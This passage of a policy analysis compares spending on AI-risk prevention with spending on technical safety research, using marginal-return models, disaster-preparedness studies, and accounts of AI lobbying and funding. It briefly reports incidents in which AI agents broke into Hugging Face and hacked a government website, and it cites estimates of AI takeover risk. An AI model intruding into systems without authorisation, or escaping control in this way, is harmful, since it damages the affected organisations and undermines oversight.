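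Companies could also relabel research they had already planned as safety work and collect matching funds. Matching only spending above the previous year's level would stop this, but officials would first need to see developers' safety budgets, which are not published.

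## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A funder who wants to reduce AI risk as much as possible should divide the money so that the last pound spent on prevention reduces the risk as much as the last pound spent on technical safety work. Nobody can apply this rule precisely, because nobody has measured either effect. In rough models, prevention is the better use of extra money if it has a fair chance of delaying dangerous systems by a year or more without rivals catching up. Otherwise, technical safety work is better.

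### The last pound on each side

Suppose a government spends £60 million a year on safety research and £40 million on a licensing office. If another £1 million would lower the risk twice as much at the office as in research, moving £1 million from research to the office lowers the total risk within the same budget. The government should keep moving money until another £1 million would lower the risk equally in either place. The two returns tend to converge as money moves because the office inspects the most dangerous developers first and the research fund pays for its strongest applications first.

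Past achievements can mislead a funder, because a research programme may have made important discoveries with its first £10 million and have no good use for another million. If one side would still have the higher marginal return after receiving the whole budget, it should get the whole budget. A small foundation with £2 million to spend is usually in this position, because its money barely changes the returns on either side. It should give the money to the side with the higher marginal return instead of dividing it in the same proportions as the best national split.

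*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) derives the same rule for a company that divides its chips among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. At the best division, the last unit of computing power is worth the same in each use. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the main obstacle to using such rules is that nobody knows how much danger a month of safety research removes.

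Paying for half of a campaign to pass a law may achieve nothing, so the last pound spent on prevention can return more than the first. In that case the funder should pay for the whole campaign or none of it. The returns on prevention and technical safety work also depend on each other, since a delay in AI development is worth more when more safety researchers can use the extra time. A fair comparison counts only work that would not have happened anyway, and includes the income that companies and customers lose through a delay.

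### Time multiplied by the square root of people

A rough model from online debate about AI safety makes the comparison concrete. It sets progress on safety equal to the time available, T, multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers, N:

progress = T × √N

Doubling the time spent on research doubles progress, but doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.4. Some research steps have to happen in order, because nobody can test an idea before someone has had it. Extra researchers also partly repeat one another's work or take less promising questions.

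In this example, all the figures are assumed. Dangerous systems are five years away, and 1,000 people work on making them safe. A funder with £100 million a year hires 250 more, at £400,000 each per year including computing and support. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the field makes 11.8% more progress in the five years, since the square root of 1.25 is 1.118.

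Spending the money on prevention matches spending it on researchers if it adds 11.8% to the time available, or about seven months. Prevention may be more of a gamble, gaining either two years or nothing. Two extra years would raise progress by 40%, so the gamble needs a 29.5% chance of success to match the researchers on average.

The square root is a guess, and the answer changes a great deal with the power (exponent) to which the model raises the number of researchers:

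| Returns to extra researchers | Progress gained from 250 more | Delay that matches it | Chance of a two-year delay that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns (exponent 1) | 25% | 15 months | 62.5% |
| Square root (exponent 0.5) | 11.8% | 7 months | 29.5% |
| Steeper diminishing returns (exponent 0.25) | 5.7% | 3.4 months | 14% |

The right exponent depends on the kind of work. When many independent teams each have their own chance of finding a single breakthrough, an extra team adds almost as much as the one before it. Extra people add much less when everybody has to coordinate on one large system.

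The cost of a researcher matters too. If automated researchers like Anthropic's did one person's work for £40,000 a year, the same budget would add the equivalent of 2,500 people and raise progress by 87%. Prevention would then have to gain more than four years to match that. So far, however, such agents have been shown to work only on faults that already have good tests.

The model can also illustrate the equal-returns rule. The first £1 million a year for research adds as much progress as 2.3 days of delay, and the hundredth million adds as much as 1.8 days. Suppose £20 million a year for prevention, spent on drafting rules and on ways to verify limits, gives a 10% chance of a two-year delay. Another £80 million would add only five percentage points to that chance.

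| Division of £100 million a year | Expected gain in progress |
|---|---|
| All on research | 11.8% |
| All on prevention | 6.0% |
| £20 million on prevention, £80 million on research | 13.9% |

If the funder has to choose one, research does better than prevention. The mixture does better than either alone because the first £20 million spent on prevention adds 4%, while the last £20 million spent on research adds only about 2%.

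### What the model leaves out

More progress doesn't always mean less risk. Suppose safety needs 30% more progress than the field is on course to make. Hiring 250 people would add only 11.8%, which isn't enough, while a 29.5% chance of a two-year delay gives a 29.5% chance of success. If the field needs only 10% more, the new researchers are certain to be enough, while the delay would still probably not happen. The two options have the same average effect on progress, so a funder's choice between them should depend partly on how hard the problem looks. People who think alignment is very difficult have good reason to prefer trying for the delay.

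The model also assumes that researchers work just as productively through the delay. A pause adds much less safety research than its length would suggest if it also stops safety teams from testing the newest models or leads companies to lay them off.

Rivals may not slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if frontier development stopped in the leading country. If a delay yields only one useful year, it raises progress by 20% instead of 40%, and prevention needs a 59% chance of success to match the research. A two-year gain therefore usually requires a rule or agreement that also binds the rival.

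Some risks have little to do with unsolved science. Alignment research won't stop criminals whose AI already does what they ask, so for misuse, the comparison should also include the benefit of spending another pound on resilience.

### Dividing a company's chips

Gan's paper on allocation looks at how a company divides its chips, instead of using a single number for researchers. It covers the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Half of the chips go to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

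The starting point is an example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of losing control of AI during those 18 months is 75%. Extra chips for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. Taking them from customers resembles technical mitigation because it causes no delay, while taking them from capability research combines mitigation with a slowdown.

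If customers give up enough chips to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, the risk falls from 75% to about 58%. Starting with more than a third of the chips in safety research and reducing that share later lowers the risk to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period under either plan. Early safety research reduces risk more because it protects against everything that comes later. When Gan assumes a 25% starting risk instead, the second plan lowers it to 14%.

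Chips for safety work can come from customers or from slowing capability research. Which source causes the smaller loss depends on what happens when the research ends. If the chips it frees can go straight to customers, slowing the research delays a large gain, so customers should give up chips instead. If customers can't use the freed chips, slowing the research causes the smaller loss. A larger safety budget also favours slowing research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. In Gan's scenario, once customers are giving up about 30% of their service, slowing research is the better way to add more safety, however useful the freed chips would be.

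This gives some support to dividing a small budget differently from a large one. At the 11.5% budget, also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point beyond what the best plan that takes chips only from customers achieves. At a budget six times larger, also slowing research lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 21%, even when customers can use all the freed chips.

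Gan also shows how slowing down can fail. Each month a model is in use adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger model. Slower progress keeps each model in use for longer without reducing the risk from the steps. If safety research taught nothing in the extra months, a steady slowdown would raise the total risk. A complete pause at the start can have a different effect, because chips pile up during it and the company later moves through the most dangerous stages faster.

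The productivity of safety research matters even more if a regulator promises to limit both danger and delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator caps the monthly risk at about 1% and lets the company finish at most 12 months late. The final model must be about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without protection. If every chip goes to safety research, the danger halves every 2.9 months, so reaching the target takes at least 17.2 of the company's 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

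A funder may learn more about how to divide its money by studying whether safety research also makes models more capable than by studying how well the research succeeds. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. In all ten versions where it doesn't make models more capable, a single division of the 11.5% budget, chosen in advance, keeps the risk within 0.15 percentage points of what the best available division would achieve. When safety research does make models more capable, a funder who doesn't know this when dividing the budget can leave the risk almost six percentage points higher than necessary.

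All these figures depend on assumed risks. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. The model therefore assumes that extra time for research is very valuable. It describes one company, treats the rival as a fixed time limit, and covers misaligned AI but not criminal use of AI. It also measures lost service, so it can't be used to work out how many pounds a government should move from one agency to another.

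### Races between companies and countries

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI and can respond to each other. A safety line, representing the state of alignment research or of public institutions, moves forward at a steady speed. Once the leading company is above the line, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

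If that chance is low, both companies race. If it is high, a race is unstable and the companies hold back near the safety line. In between, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but it doesn't rule out a race even when it is almost as fast as top development speed. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company with a hidden model can build a lead before its rival reacts.

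Research money can therefore support prevention by moving the safety line forward faster. Money for testers who see companies' internal models can also support prevention. The result gives less reason to expect voluntary restraint when a disaster would mainly hurt other people, because the two companies care only about their own profits.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a competing developer may not slow down: the developer values early profits more than later ones, others bear part of the danger, and the first to finish wins a prize. Liability could make a developer pay for some of the danger, but it leaves the prize in place. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. A grant to a new developer could therefore make the race worse,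 even if that developer has a good safety plan.

Countries may have more reason to stop racing than people assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. If the race ends safely, the loser still gets part of the winner's payoff. When winning brings only a small advantage, racing gains little and adds danger, so self-interest can lead both countries to stop. This result depends heavily on the size of that advantage, and governments that expect AI to decide wars will probably think it is very large.

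### Prevention first

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers, argues that companies already ignore good methods. By one rating, the best company scores 35% on safety, and a company that adopted the industry's best existing practices would score 59%. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem but doubts that companies will take them. If that's right, companies may ignore new methods too.

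The essay also cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, that a strong international agreement would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% in roughly today's conditions to about 7%. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. Part of the reduction would come from safety research done in the extra time the agreement allows, so not all of it should be credited to prevention.

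The weakest step in the argument is inferring the value of money spent seeking an agreement from the value of the agreement itself. The essay reports that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which suggests that advocates are scarce but doesn't measure what another one would achieve. It also cites evidence that a ten-minute doorstep conversation changes opinions only slightly, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times. Its author declares an interest, since the think tank does this work. In the example above, a funder still has to judge whether £100 million a year gives a 29.5% or a 3% chance of a two-year delay.

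Short timelines strengthen the case for delay. Extra researchers raise progress by the same percentage however long they have, but two more years matter much more if there were only two to begin with:

| Years until dangerous systems | Delay that matches 250 more researchers | Chance of a two-year delay that matches them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 months | 11.8% |
| 5 | 7 months | 29.5% |
| 10 | 14 months | 59% |

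These figures depend on prevention working before the deadline. A new licensing law may take more than two years to pass and put into practice. If little time is left, prevention money is best spent on using powers that already exist, such as export rules and the European Commission's power to restrict a model. Over ten years, a funder can pay for slower work, including inspection equipment and training officials for an agreement that no government would sign today.

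### Technical work first

A funder can award technical research grants this year without waiting for a legislature, and a published method can help developers in every country, including those that would ignore a pause. The results are also less uncertain, which matters if the field is already close to what it needs. If AI development can't be delayed, technical work and resilience are the main ways left to lower the risk.

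However, developers may not use the results, and some recruits may come from other safety jobs. If only 100 of the 250 recruits are new to the field, progress rises by 4.9%, and a three-month delay is enough to match that gain.

Short timelines weaken the case for training recruits. If recruits need a year before they are useful, 250 of them add only 5.9% over two years, against 9.4% over five. A funder who expects short timelines should pay for experienced people, computing and applying methods that already work. With ten years or more, doctoral places and new university groups make more sense.

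The timing of research matters as well as the amount. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* points out that most advocates of a pause implicitly expect safety research to go faster in future, unless they want a very long pause. Suppose researchers are three times as productive in the last of the five years as in each of the others, because they have much better AI tools by then. An extra year at that rate would add 43% to total progress, while an extra year at today's rate would add 14%, so a pause near the end would add three times as much progress as one now.

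Spending the whole £500 million research budget in the last year would hire 1,250 people and raise progress by 21%, almost twice as much as spending it evenly, but only if the funder knows which year is the last and that many qualified people are available at once. In Gan's scenario, danger also builds up throughout the period, so late research can't protect against what has already gone wrong. Safety research in that scenario should get a falling share of chips relative to customers, even if it becomes three times as productive.

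### A mixed portfolio

Splitting the budget makes sense when each side has a few cheap, good projects and many weaker ones, as in the £20 million example. It also makes sense because spending on one side makes spending on the other more valuable. In the simple model, 250 more researchers add 11.8% and a two-year delay adds 40%, but together they add 56.5% because the new researchers also work during the extra two years.

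Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to split the budget. A funder who cares only about the average reduction in risk doesn't gain by splitting money between a good option and a poor one, however unsure it is about both. Splitting helps if early results will show which side deserves more, or if a failure on one side makes the other more valuable. For example, technical work becomes more valuable if talks on an agreement collapse. A split budget therefore needs a date for reallocating the money and somebody with the authority to do it.

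If about two years remain, the budget would favour existing legal powers, proven safeguards and resilience, because all three can start quickly. If ten or more remain, it could favour training and research while a small team prepares the rules and inspections that a late pause would need. A funder unsure of the date should pay for that preparation early, because it costs little compared with the research and nobody can build an inspection system in the few months after a warning.

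## Why do governments often pay after harm and not before it?

The best available estimates suggest that preparing for a disaster costs less than repairing the damage, but governments have long spent far more on repair. American voters have encouraged this by rewarding presidents for relief but not for preparation. AI funding only partly follows this pattern. Britain was paying for AI testing in 2023, before any major incident. Congress had approved no new money for AI testing by early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

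### Votes for relief

From 1985 to 2004 the American government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on natural disaster relief, about sixteen times the $195 million a year it spent on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters gave presidents a reason to spend this way.

The study compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood barriers and hurricane planning. The method compares each county with itself at other elections, so a county that always leans towards one party doesn't distort the result. It also removes the national swing and allows for disaster damage and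 the governing party's previous vote in the county.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Like preparedness spending, shared relief such as money for clearing debris won no votes, so voters may have been responding more to receiving money themselves than to whether it was spent before or after the disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

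Counties that had voted more strongly for the president's party got more relief. Healy and Malhotra allowed for this, but a president who sent money to places where support was already growing could still produce a similar result. This probably doesn't explain all of the difference between relief and preparedness, because that difference is large.

### How much preparation saves

Healy and Malhotra also compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money it had received over the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in that money was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Nationally, 1% of the money was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so an extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. Because flood barriers last longer than one cycle, the total saving is about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and barriers that lose 6% of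 their value a year.

The $15 estimate is uncertain. Statistical error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The conversion into dollars is also generous, because it applies the 0.105% cut to damage in the whole country. About two-thirds of counties got no preparedness money in the three years before a typical election, so a 1% increase would still leave them with none. If the counties that did get money suffered half of the damage, the saving would be about $7.50.

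Healy and Malhotra's estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness saves about $15 in future damage may be too high, partly because of when grants were made. Until 1995 most federal grants for reducing future damage followed a recent disaster, and a county that has just had an unusually bad flood will probably have a few milder years whatever it builds. Allowing for earlier damage lowered the estimated effect by about a fifth, but may not have removed all of this distortion. Healy and Malhotra also concede that $15 is an average, and that the next project would probably save less than those already built.

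Engineers have reached the same conclusion by modelling how hazards damage buildings. The figures below come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) and cover floods, hurricanes, wind, earthquakes and wildfires in the United States.

| Measure | Benefit for each $1 |
|---|---|
| Adopting up-to-date building codes | $11 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 |
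| Strengthening existing buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $4 |
| Federal grants for reducing damage | $6 |

The federal grants cost $27 billion over 23 years and should eventually save $160 billion, about six times as much. That ratio depends heavily on the discount rate, and the calculation discounts future savings only at the government's cost of borrowing. A steady yearly saving over 75 years is worth about 39 times its yearly value at a 2% discount rate but only 14 times at 7%, which would cut the ratio from 6 to about 2. The assumed life of a building matters less. The 2018 edition assumed 75 years instead of 50, according to EESI, an environmental policy group in Washington, which adds about a quarter to the savings at a 2% rate.

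The American housing department paid for the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), but the report lists the International Code Council, which writes model building codes, among the funders of earlier editions. Building codes have the highest ratio in the table. This funding doesn't make the ratio wrong, but it is a reason to want an estimate from someone with no stake in codes.

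### Prevention in health budgets

*Health at a Glance 2025* (OECD, 2025) reports that prevention took 3% of health spending in 2023 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share had risen to 6% during the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell back to its historical level. According to the OECD, much of the increase paid for temporary emergency measures rather than planned investment. Much of the extra money counted as prevention was therefore a response to a disaster already under way.

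A share of 3% doesn't by itself show that countries spend too little. Health budgets leave out some of the most effective prevention, such as tobacco taxes and clean-air rules. The share can also fall while spending on prevention rises, if hospital costs grow faster. Picci (2025), in *The hidden fragility of preventive health spending*, found that poorer countries tend to devote a larger share of their health spending to prevention than richer ones, which doesn't mean their health systems are better funded. The OECD says many preventive measures are highly cost-effective, which supports spending more on those measures but not on the whole category.

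### Why preparation is hard to sell

The usual explanation is that successful prevention is invisible. A family whose house stays dry doesn't know that it would have flooded without the new barrier. Healy and Malhotra tested one version of this explanation by checking whether voters rewarded the largest projects, which are easier to notice, and found that they didn't. The study had no data on news coverage, so invisibility may still be part of the answer.

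One programme suggests that governments can make preparation visible. In the late 1990s Project Impact gave 57 American communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who ran the programme, improved their vote by 1.9 percentage points more in those communities than elsewhere, though the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled it on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where some people credit the programme with limiting the damage.

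Short terms of office may give politicians another reason to wait, since a president who pays for a levee could be protecting a successor's voters. But voters ignored even the projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45% of preparedness money, so short terms don't explain why voters fail to reward preparedness.

The costs of prevention can also fall on a few firms that know exactly what they stand to lose. The disaster study can't test this, because all taxpayers share the cost of a flood barrier. When a government refuses an AI licence, one company loses a product, while the people protected never learn who they are. No company has the same reason to oppose resilience spending, and some firms receive contracts from it. If so, governments should find resilience easier to fund than licensing, even without any lobbying. Britain's October 2026 package is consistent with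 this, since most of its AI security money goes to resilience and none to licensing.

Separate budgets make the problem worse. Preparation competes with schools and roads in the yearly budget, while a legislature can pass relief as an emergency measure, outside the ordinary spending limits. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government provided more than $94.8 billion in relief, but a 2006 law provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. The department that pays for prevention also may not get the savings. Britain's technology ministry pays for AISI, but if a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, the health department bears the cost.

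A very large disaster can temporarily overcome the reluctance to pay for prevention. Officials in California had warned of severe flooding in the Central Valley before Katrina, but voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control only afterwards, with 64% in favour. In New Orleans in late 2006, 30% of residents put levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named them as the top concern. The two questions differed, which explains part of the fall but probably not most of it. Something similar had happened in the city before. After a hurricane in 1965, the government set out to improve the levees by 1978, then moved the date to 1991 and later to 2008. Katrina struck before the work was finished.

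### AI money and AI incidents

Paying after harm can mean compensating victims and repairing damage, or buying prevention only once a disaster has shown the need for it. The evidence on votes concerns repair, whereas almost all of the new AI money is meant to prevent or limit the next incident. The dates can show only whether governments waited for harm before preparing.

| Date | Warning or incident | Public money |
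|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No major AI incident | Britain and the United States open their testing institutes |
| June 2025 | No major AI incident | Britain plans £240 million for AISI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model found thousands of software flaws in tests | Britain adds £90 million for cyber resilience over three years |
| June 2026 | None in public | A House committee approves $20 million a year for CAISI, which has not become law |
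| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| September 2026 | News emerges that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website | A US stopgap law keeps agencies largely at 2026 levels |
| 22 October 2026 | Organisations shut down websites after AI models find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language | None |
| 24–28 October 2026 | None | Britain announces £415 million for AI security, then £40 million for a new unit |

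Britain's record is mixed, because it committed a substantial part of its money before the July break-in. That part came to £330 million, made up of £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 and £90 million that the UK Government (2026) announced in April. It has since announced about £455 million, though for an unstated number of years. An institute was also cheap in 2023, and a minister can open one in public, which isn't possible with a safer hospital network.

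AISI's budget is the best evidence that incidents mattered, because the government had planned a cut before July and then added money in October. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to growing concern over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The £40 million will create a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents act out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury probably would not have approved that unit a year earlier.

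Other parts of the package began earlier. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, proposed the National Cyber Shield in April (Computer Weekly, *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*), six months before it received £60 million. He cited what Mythos had done in tests, so a warning was enough to start the plan. He also cited more than 200 nationally significant cyberattacks in a year, double the previous year's total, so some harm had come first, though not from AI agents. The PHP shutdowns came two days before the announcement, too late to have shaped much of it, and a Budget was due in October anyway.

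In the United States, harm has so far led to public statements but no new funding. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the incident underscored the urgency of CAISI's work, FedScoop reported. But he had proposed a much larger budget in June, so the incident strengthened an argument he was already making. The president's request for a larger CAISI and the request for more export enforcement both date from the spring.

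By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Senators drafting the Treasury's 2027 budget asked for a briefing on how AI could threaten banks but left the department's cybersecurity account at $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

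The lack of an increase so far is weak evidence that Congress is unwilling to pay. The stopgap law leaves little room for new spending, and the large sums for levees after Katrina also took until the following year. The July break-in killed nobody, so it may be too small to prompt spending the way a hurricane does. If the final 2027 budget has no increase either, timing will be a less convincing explanation.

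### The November exit polls

AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly because of data centres. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most voters also thought AI would do more harm than good. The economy and the state of democracy still ranked higher in CBS News' national exit poll (2026).

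These answers don't show that voters would reward spending on AI safety. "More harm than good" could refer to lost jobs, electricity bills or human extinction, and earlier CBS polling traced opposition to data centres to their effects on the environment and local resources. Unlike the floods that a barrier prevents, a data centre's harms are local and easy to see. A politician who blocks a data centre can point to the empty field, but one who funds model testing has nothing similar to show.

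The disaster study would also be hard to repeat for AI, because its method depends on some counties getting more money than others, and CAISI's work protects either every county or none. But cyber defence grants to hospitals would vary by place, so researchers could test whether voters notice them.

Most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, and Senator Bernie Sanders took the results as a reason for a national ban. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a libertarian think tank that opposes such a ban, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. In principle, limits on data centres are a crude form of prevention, since they could restrict the computing power available for training. But a county can only keep a data centre off its own land, and companies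 can build elsewhere. Google, for example, has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

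## How do AI companies influence the choice?

AI companies spend most of their political money trying to influence rules rather than research budgets. In 2025 and 2026 they lobbied over chip sales, state laws and the release of new models, and they funded both sides of an election fight about regulation. They also gave money and services to British safety programmes, but only for technical work and resilience. This gives some support to the claim that industry steers governments away from upstream prevention. But the companies disagree with one another, and some ask for binding rules.

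### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying federal officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying, since Nvidia uses one from the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The filings are therefore more useful for tracking the trend than for comparing the companies' spending.

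Larger technology companies spend more on lobbying, but their spending has grown less. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Nvidia's spending, however, rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six AI and technology companies early that year, more than one for every two members of Congress. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is thirteen times CAISI's appropriation, but much of the work was unrelated to safety. Anthropic's latest filing lists children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity.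 OpenAI's covers security tests for its models and legal protection for competitors that share safety information. The companies don't have to report how much they spent on each subject or which side they took.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies were lobbying as much to win government support as to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

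The 23 technology companies and associations with the largest declared budgets spend €73 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, 58% more than in 2020. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives this figure, which two campaign groups compiled from the EU's lobbying register. Meta declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Financial Times analysis which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than any European company.

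Companies' access to officials may matter more than their money. The European Commission held five workshops while it drafted the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens data protection and AI rules. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of whom 114 represented companies and nine civil society. The AI part became law in July 2026 and postponed duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review. But the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a frontier model, the strongest form of upstream prevention in European law, took effect in August as planned despite record lobbying.

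### Money on both sides of an election

American companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light set of national rules | Stricter oversight |
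| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, and Anthropic gave about half of that, or roughly $40 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

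Leading the Future has a better record partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

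Few of these advertisements gave voters a choice about AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future planned to campaign on subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Winners who benefited from those ads still know who paid for them. The donors also need less from a new member of Congress than their opponents do, because a bill must pass both chambers, and a determined minority in the Senate can block it.

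Neither network campaigned to raise or cut funding for alignment research. The companies and their critics are fighting over rules, so legislators can much more easily support a research grant without making enemies.

### Investors in government

President Trump chose two venture capitalists, David Sacks as his first AI czar and Sriram Krishnan as senior AI policy adviser. Both have left those posts, but the Associated Press reports that Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council and that Trump has asked the council for a report on AI's risks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's new AI group.

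The administration approved the H200 sales and began a legal campaign against state AI laws while Sacks and Krishnan were in office. Their views may have influenced both decisions, but a president who already wanted light regulation would have chosen people who agreed with him.

### Nvidia and the H200

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the administration for months before its December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Huang had developed a close relationship with Trump, and lobbying reports don't list a chief executive's time or personal access, so the $6 million in Nvidia's 2025 filings probably understates the effort.

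Nvidia had a large incentive to lobby. The estimate for one quarter implies that the chip restrictions cost it $32 billion a year in sales. If 25% of that would have been profit, $6 million of lobbying was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of making a year's worth of those sales by about 1 in 1,300. Any gain in safety from keeping the controls would be spread across millions of people, none of whom would benefit enough to hire a lobbyist.

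The decision had other possible causes besides lobbying. It came weeks after a trade truce between the United States and China, and the US government was to collect a 25% fee on each sale. Supporters also argued that China's developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it. Without records of what officials discussed, nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

The Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers. Lau and colleagues also describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. The department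 put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

Congress may now reverse the policy. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic lobbied on that bill too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly defended chip controls since January 2025, so two of the industry's biggest lobbying spenders were probably working against each other.

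Nvidia did not need to oppose the larger budget proposed for the bureau that enforces export controls, because easier licensing helped it just as much as blocking the budget would have.

### The fight over state laws

Under federal preemption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many AI companies want this because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states. It matters for preventing AI risk because states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not.

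| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A House bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | An order cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| March 2026 | The White House proposed a framework that would override state laws | Congress has not adopted it |
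| June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted a three-year ban on some state rules | Neither chamber has voted on it |

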